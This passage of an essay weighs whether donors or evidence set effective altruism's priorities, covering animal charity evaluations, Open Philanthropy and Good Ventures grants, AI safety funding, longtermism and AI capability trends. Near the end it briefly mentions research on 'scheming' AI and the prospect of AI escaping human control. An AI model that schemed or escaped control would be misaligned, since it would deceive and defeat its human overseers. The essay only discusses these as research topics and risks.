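- how many animals of the relevant kind live in a country, and how much each could gain;
- how likely the work is to succeed there;
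- how little funding the country already receives;
- how much influence the country has on others.

Staff then discuss the applicants and vote on which to evaluate. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Apply for Charity Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation had 24 eligible applicants last year, evaluated nine of them and recommended five. The organisation estimates the cost-effectiveness of each charity it evaluates and examines the charity's theory of change, which is its account of how its work leads to better lives for animals. Animal Charity Evaluators introduced the theory-of-change assessment to complement the cost-effectiveness estimate, and this partly answers the complaint about measurement.

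Still, the screening model measures neglect by country, so it doesn't pick up a neglected community inside a well-funded country. An evaluator could therefore miss Sanders's work even if no donor had an opinion about it.

In November 2025 the organisation had ten recommended charities. Counting roughly as Crary did, nine of them work on farmed or fished animals, and six of those nine mainly seek better welfare standards. That proportion has fallen from three quarters to two thirds. The other three promote plant-based food in Brazil, Denmark and China. The Danish group lobbies its government and has influenced the equivalent of $65 million in public funding for plant-based food. The organisation therefore does recommend political work aimed at a whole food system, though it helps that the result could be quantified in this case. Mak (2026) opened the next round in June with *Announcing the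 Charities Under Evaluation in 2026*.

Faunalytics, one of Crary's nine, had been on the list since 2015 but lost its rating in 2025. The evaluator praised its research but judged that an extra dollar would do more elsewhere, largely because research affects animals so indirectly. According to Faunalytics' *The Quiet Power Of Research* (2025), the grant that came with the status supplied about 15% of the group's funding. Faunalytics objects that frameworks inspired by EA favour direct, short-term work over work that improves many other organisations. Crary made a similar objection in 2021.

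The evaluator advised Faunalytics to do more case studies and to estimate what would have happened without its research. Faunalytics answered publicly that such tracking is expensive and tires out the advocates it surveys. It still made better impact evaluation one of the ten projects in its next strategic plan, which overlaps with some of the evaluator's advice. Nothing in its account suggests that a donor asked for this decision. Funding followed the rating, but Faunalytics says its mission has not changed.

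### One grantmaker's share

Evaluators influence less money than Crary's word "king-makers" suggests. *Meet the candidates donation election 2025* (2025) credits Animal Charity Evaluators with influencing $12.3 million in donations in its 2024–25 financial year, about half of which would not otherwise have gone to its recommended charities. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, matters much more. In a public Q&A thread that Tremlett set up in May 2024, Lewis Bollard, who runs its farm animal programme, estimated that the programme supplied about a quarter of the world's spending on farmed-animal advocacy, and half to two thirds of the part he considered evidence-based or aligned with EA.

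Bollard also said that groups that get most of their money from Open Philanthropy are often wary of investing in long-term growth because they are nervous about relying on one funder. This is good evidence for part of the critics' story, since it comes from the funder. It shows that dependence changes how charities behave, but not that they replace their missions with his. Bollard said that he avoids telling grantees how to run their organisations, limits how much of a group's budget he supplies, and spends part of his time looking for other large donors.

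When asked to rank methods by how optimistic he was about them, Bollard put corporate welfare campaigns first and alternative proteins second. Persuading people to be vegan came ninth of eleven, just above reforming whole food systems and helping farmers switch to other work. Several of the book's contributors would rank these very differently. Another questioner asked whether he allowed for the fact that social change tends to come in sudden jumps. Bollard replied that he sees moderates winning by modest steps in the American civil rights movement, the campaign for gay marriage and the abolition of slavery in Britain, but added, "I suspect this is largely me projecting my beliefs on the past." The outlook of one well-read official affects a quarter of the field's money, and we don't need a measurement or a billionaire's instructions to explain that influence.

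Outsiders would find it hard to check Bollard's reasoning from the grant records. A questioner complained that the write-ups of even large grants are only one paragraph long. Bollard accepted the criticism as fair but thought the drawbacks of longer write-ups outweighed the benefits. He used to publish grant applications, and the meat industry used one from the *Guardian* to argue that the newspaper's coverage of factory farming was biased.

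Some evidence supports his first choice. Advocates say that 47% of laying hens in the United States and 62% in the European Union are cage-free, in an industry that had no plans to give up cages. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* lists 141 new cage-free commitments won in 2024 by the Open Wing Alliance, a network that Open Philanthropy funds.

Pledges about chickens raised for meat have done worse. Bollard said that most American companies that had promised to switch to healthier, slower-growing breeds had made no progress, probably because this was the most expensive part of the pledge. He also said that most big producers refused to supply such birds even when customers asked. In Danish and Dutch shops, almost all the chicken now comes from these breeds. Critics of cooperation with meat companies can fairly cite the American failure as a sign that companies keep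 the promises that cost them least. But large numbers of hens are now out of cages, and a funder who paid for more of the same work because of that would be following evidence.

### The causes Good Ventures dropped

The clearest case of donors overruling their advisers came after the book appeared. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. The foundation said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that it was "not reflective of the value of their work". It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, and acknowledged that it was probably passing up significant opportunities to do good.

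Good Ventures published no list of the areas it had dropped. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, a commenter named wild animals and all invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, as dropped areas. Moskovitz wrote there that he was not convinced about funding work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs: "I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet." He also thought that some unusual causes harmed the movement's reputation. The budget for farm animals stayed the same, so the money went to other work within that programme.

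Moskovitz and Tuna did steer the choice of causes as donors, but their case doesn't fit the book's picture very well. The activists complain that donors' calculations push out work that people care about. Moskovitz and Tuna instead pulled back from causes that EA's calculations favour, such as the welfare of shrimp, which are farmed in the trillions, and kept those that more people would recognise.

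The same discussion lends some support to Crary's remark about silence. A critic who runs a project outside animal advocacy told Moskovitz that people at and around Open Philanthropy had become afraid to speak or act freely. Moskovitz agreed that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but wrote that he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

Because of the decision, Wild Animal Initiative, which builds up the scientific study of wild animals' welfare, lost a funder that supplied about half its budget. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reports that the Navigation Fund, a new grantmaker, made a non-binding commitment to replace the lost money through 2026 for all the regular grantees affected. Wild Animal Initiative still scaled back its plans, expecting to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80%, but it didn't take up work on chickens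 to win the money back. It set out to find enough small donors to manage without either foundation by the end of 2027.

In November 2025, Animal Charity Evaluators re-evaluated Wild Animal Initiative and the Shrimp Welfare Project and renewed its recommendation of both, even though Good Ventures had stopped funding the areas they work in. This suggests that the evaluator doesn't take its priorities from Good Ventures, the field's largest donor.

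The field may keep depending on a few rich people for now, though not necessarily the same ones. The four largest funds in EA's animal work are looking for about $120 million in new money, and *The $120 Million Question* is partly an appeal to new major donors at the AI company Anthropic.

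## Did donors or evidence make artificial intelligence a priority?

People argued that AI might be the most important cause for donors years before anyone gave large sums to it, so donors didn't invent the idea. But donors may be the reason it spread, which is roughly what Crary has come to believe. They also now influence which AI research gets done.

### How AI entered the criticism

Crary doesn't discuss AI in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. She mentions Open Philanthropy as a group that deals with both people and animals, though by 2021 it had been funding AI safety for six years.

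According to his comment on Chappell's review, Halteman wrote in the 2023 book that a reasonable person might think it too costly to spend millions on "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years", meaning an AI whose goals conflict with people's. He added that some spending on such risks could still be wise. Weltman says the chapter's objection is that supposedly effective donations go to highly educated, affluent people working on AI. This is a fair point about who receives the money, but it would apply to most medical research too.

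John Sanbonmatsu's chapter is about capitalism and reification, which means treating relations between people as if they were things. He argues that capitalism makes poor people ill, and that effective altruists are wrong to identify the biggest problems as "global health, factory farming, and existential threats". He expects a catastrophe too, but from a different cause than the ones effective altruists worry about. He predicts that they will go on celebrating small improvements until the whole system collapses and billions starve.

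In the coda, the editors discuss longtermism alone, though Weltman says they do so in very broad terms, and Chappell found only sneering there.

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 gave the critics a larger audience. The next month, Gruen wrote in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, a post promoting the book, that "catastrophic financial hustles" in cryptocurrency had started to expose EA's dangers. But in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary called the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event". She thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if all its donors obeyed the law, because it excuses people who profit from the systems that most endanger the future. Her argument is stronger than one based on FTX, because a donor's fraud is weak evidence about the ideas the donor funded.

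### AI or climate change?

In the 2023 article, Crary makes her main argument about AI by comparing it with climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank AI and engineered pathogens higher because they doubt that warming would kill everyone. Ord wrote that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess was that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Ord thinks climate change is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability that leads to other disasters. Crary doesn't see why that makes it less urgent. She suggests that AI ranks higher because, considered in isolation, it looks like a problem longtermists' own tools can handle. Serious action on the climate would require social changes that she says billionaires find repugnant.

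Ord's estimates are a simpler explanation. In his 2020 book, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. On those figures, reducing the AI risk by a hundredth would do as much good as eliminating the direct risk from climate change. Effective altruists also prefer problems that attract little money, and climate change attracts far more than AI safety does. They could therefore rank AI above climate change without a donor asking them to.

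But one in ten is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Before anyone can calculate an expected value, they also have to list the ways the future might go, and Pettigrew thinks the most widely discussed scenarios come from a few prominent voices or from science fiction. If he is right, AI's high ranking may owe more to the imagination of the people making the list than to evidence or money.

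Crary also rejects longtermism's moral premise. Many people feel that how well people live matters, but that it is neutral whether more of them come to exist. Longtermists say instead that each additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Crary thinks both sides are confused because they try to value extra people from no particular standpoint. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists her among several critics who think longtermism is so clearly false that it would still be false if many more future people were at stake.

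However, the case for working on AI doesn't need that premise. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected loss would be about eight million lives, even without counting future people. Someone could accept Crary's whole argument against longtermism and still think work on AI deserves a great deal of money, provided the danger is real and fairly near.

Singer, himself an effective altruist, rejects the longtermist turn. In a 2021 column that Crary quotes, he doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is worthwhile even if it isn't, and that if it is, such help is about as likely to improve the future as almost anything else. Crary thinks this leaves the deeper fault in place, because EA can't recognise unjust social structures in the present either. But Singer's dissent complicates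 her account of money. She cites his praise of billionaires as a sign that EA is comfortable with wealth, yet being comfortable with wealth hasn't led him to put AI first.

### Which came first?

Crary gives a fuller history in her April 2026 talk in Delft. The table sets her main dates beside a few about funding.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Transhumanists exchange ideas on the Extropian email list, which Bostrom joins as a graduate student |
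| 1998 | Bostrom co-founds the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2002 | Bostrom introduces the term "existential risk" |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste" |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2006 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel start the Singularity Summit |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky mentions effective altruism in a blog post |
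| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy takes up AI safety |
| 2017 | MacAskill coins "longtermism" |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives $650 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | FTX's Future Fund commits millions to EA groups, and FTX goes bankrupt |

Other accounts support the outline. In *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman traces EA's agenda to the same people and cites a 2006 paper by Bostrom and Ord. The New Republic reports that MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with Bostrom's institute in 2012.

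Some of the links are weaker than their dates make them seem. The 2007 post, *Scope Insensitivity*, is about people who would pay roughly as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. It shows that Yudkowsky and the founders of EA shared a habit of counting how many would be helped, but it has nothing to do with AI. Crary only infers that Ord, who was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, "would have been aware" of routes from there to EA. She offers no evidence for her claim that EA's skill at raising money came from its AI ties, and EA's largest funder came to it through GiveWell and global poverty.

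Gleiberman makes a stronger charge, calling EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" that also serves the financial interests of technology billionaires. Her own evidence limits the claim about billionaires. In 2002, seven years before Giving What We Can existed, Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, was already telling people with little to give that AI was the best use of charitable money, and asking where else "a small donation would do more good". Later funders' interests can't explain where that argument came from, though they could explain why it survived. And at least one rich patron was involved before EA existed, since Thiel had a part in the 2006 conference.

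Crary's examples of funding all came after Bostrom's paper on existential risk, and Buterin's gift came nineteen years after it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $14 million, about a fiftieth of Buterin's gift. Crary cites these gifts as an example of "AI billionaires" funding institutes with researchers whom technology leaders praise, but Buterin, by far the largest donor of the three, made his fortune in cryptocurrency. At most, these examples suggest that donors selected which existing ideas to support.

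Ageing research offers a useful comparison for judging whether donors set EA's priorities. Gleiberman notes that in 2006 the transhumanist Aubrey de Grey argued in the same style that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry, since ageing kills over 100,000 people a day. Ageing billionaires have an obvious interest in such a cure. But ageing research isn't among the current EA causes that MacAskill (2025) lists in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*: global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and work on the movement itself. If the tastes of the rich had mostly determined EA's causes, ageing research should have been more prominent.

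### What the grants show

We can learn little about AI from the largest numbers in this debate. The estimates of $46 billion and $30 billion in pledges to EA cover every cause. Crary puts the money that EA groups directed each year at over $400 million, about one per cent of either estimate.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published around the end of 2025, reports that Coefficient Giving, EA's largest grantmaker, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, or roughly $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, or $1.5 billion a year. The periods differ, and AI grants may have risen in 2026, but Coefficient Giving has not abandoned poor people for AI.

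Still, $100 million goes much further in a small field. EA donors supply only a small part of the world's spending on health or animals, but Transformer finds that they dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up early and partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest. Their dominance fits the critics' account, but we would also expect it if grantmakers looked for problems that others ignored. Crary notes that the 2022 grants of Open Philanthropy's longtermist wing, the FTX Future Fund and a third funder, Longview Philanthropy, broadly match the priorities in Ord's and MacAskill's books. We can't tell from this match whether the money followed the books or the other way round. It would help more to compare each cause's yearly grant totals with the dates when grantmakers changed their rankings.

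FTX provides a rough test of whether donors shaped EA's priorities. MacAskill met its future chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT and had not yet made his fortune, and encouraged him to try earning to give. The Future Fund later committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview, which MacAskill advises, and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other groups he is connected with. Crary rightly points out that the movement's leaders were advising a fund that paid their own organisations. But Bankman-Fried seems to have got his ideas about giving from the movement.

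EA's interest in AI grew after FTX's money disappeared, which shows that the cause could survive the loss of one very large donor. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are displacing EA groups on university campuses. This growth is imperfect evidence that the interest didn't depend on FTX's money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and Coefficient Giving continued to pay for much of the work.

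The clearest signs of donor influence concern which kinds of AI research get support. Many young safety researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Transformer also quotes two researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics towards the field: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These are insiders' opinions, but they describe how donors influence research, which Crary doesn't do for AI.

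Salaries also influence what people work on. MacAskill says a safety researcher at some companies could start on about $1 million a year including shares, while a public campaigner earns much less and gets "a lot more hate". Someone equally worried about AI could easily choose the company job. He also says very few people in EA now work on which new causes deserve attention. The present ranking of causes may therefore last partly because hardly anyone is re-examining it.

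The next large donors may have a direct financial interest in AI. MacAskill expects rising AI valuations to leave hundreds of people with a great deal to give away, billions of dollars in total. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their gifts will be larger if Anthropic's shares rise. A law or public campaign that slowed AI development could lower the share price, and groups hoping for grants would know that. This conflict of interest can't explain why EA took up AI, because Anthropic didn't exist then, but it is a good reason to watch whether the new donors fund work that could cost their company money.

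### Researchers outside the movement

If EA's money explained the concern about AI, researchers who don't depend on that money should be much less worried, and for a long time they were. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the people who worried about extinction "very fringe". EA donors who funded work on this risk in 2015 were therefore acting on an argument that most experts had not accepted, whether or not it was correct.

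Opinion has since changed. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities. *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks could lead to the end of humanity. Both were famous for their work on neural networks long before EA was rich. To show how people in the longtermist camp dismiss issues such as racial justice, Crary quotes in her talk a remark that other harms are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Hinton said this in an interview after leaving Google in 2023. One can think him callous, but he reached that ranking without needing a grant from EA.

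Effective altruists had funded AI safety for years before most academics took an interest. Those academics changed their minds as the models improved, which suggests that progress in AI did more than grants to persuade them, although grants paid to train many of the students who now work in the field.

Agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many of them know one another. Transformer quotes a paper whose authors compare studies of "scheming" AI with research from fifty years ago that overstated apes' ability to learn language. They blame confirmation bias and groupthink among people who are sincerely worried. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so at least one grantee is willing to publish criticism of the field.

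### Does longtermism excuse the AI companies?

In Delft, Crary turned from donors' support for longtermism to how longtermism helps AI companies. If advanced AI is how we reach a future that might hold trillions of happy digital people, then pollution, biased algorithms and badly treated workers can look like minor harms. She thinks the companies use this reasoning to present their race to build AI as philanthropy, and quotes Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy".

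Other writers have described similar mechanisms. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* asks readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that could do harm now and wipe out humanity later. The billionaire might welcome a debate about the distant danger if it drew attention away from the present one. The writers don't doubt MacAskill's good intentions. Transformer describes AI executives who warn that their products could be catastrophic, then say they must build them before less responsible people do.

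But longtermism is a poor justification for racing to build AI. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing the whole future matters more than speed, even though he calculated that each second's delay in colonising nearby galaxies would lose more than 10<sup>29</sup> lives. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that time, or ten million years of delay. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic should stop building AI for decades if that would make it even slightly safer.

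Some longtermists have drawn that conclusion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from Musk and Buterin, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Crary herself reports that Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. MacAskill says EA has become controversial partly because the technology industry was angry about the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the right was angry about a California AI safety bill. If the industry relied on the movement for moral cover, it would have little reason to be so annoyed with it.

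Gleiberman answers that transhumanists learned to warn about dangers as a kind of inoculation, admitting a technology's faults in order to protect it. That may describe some company executives, but as a general theory it is too flexible, since it would count both praise for AI and warnings about AI as promotion. Calls for a pause are a better test, because a pause would cost the companies money. Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded the AI company xAI the same year, so his case fits Crary's argument much better than the institute's does.

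Crary also says that since Donald Trump returned to office, AI leaders have moved from worrying about extinction towards enthusiasm for building faster. If so, they dropped the warnings when these became inconvenient. Companies seem able to use longtermism to make their products sound momentous while ignoring its arguments for slowing down.

People can share her complaint about neglected present harms without denying the larger danger. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on human-level AI, because existing models already need governing.

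Crary does doubt the danger, though. She argues that language models would need agency to improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. By agency she means the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She sees no reason to expect language models to develop this ability, and she calls the belief that human-level AI is imminent "more religious than scientific" if it rests on hopes that new abilities will simply emerge.

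Recent progress in AI has made the practical part of that doubt out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The tests don't show that a model reflects on its impulses in Crary's sense, but a model that can do a day of a skilled person's work can do a good deal of AI research whether it reflects or not. These results don't prove that AI will escape human control or explain why a foundation made a grant in 2015. They do mean that a critic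 who thinks donors chose AI for bad reasons still has to address the risk.
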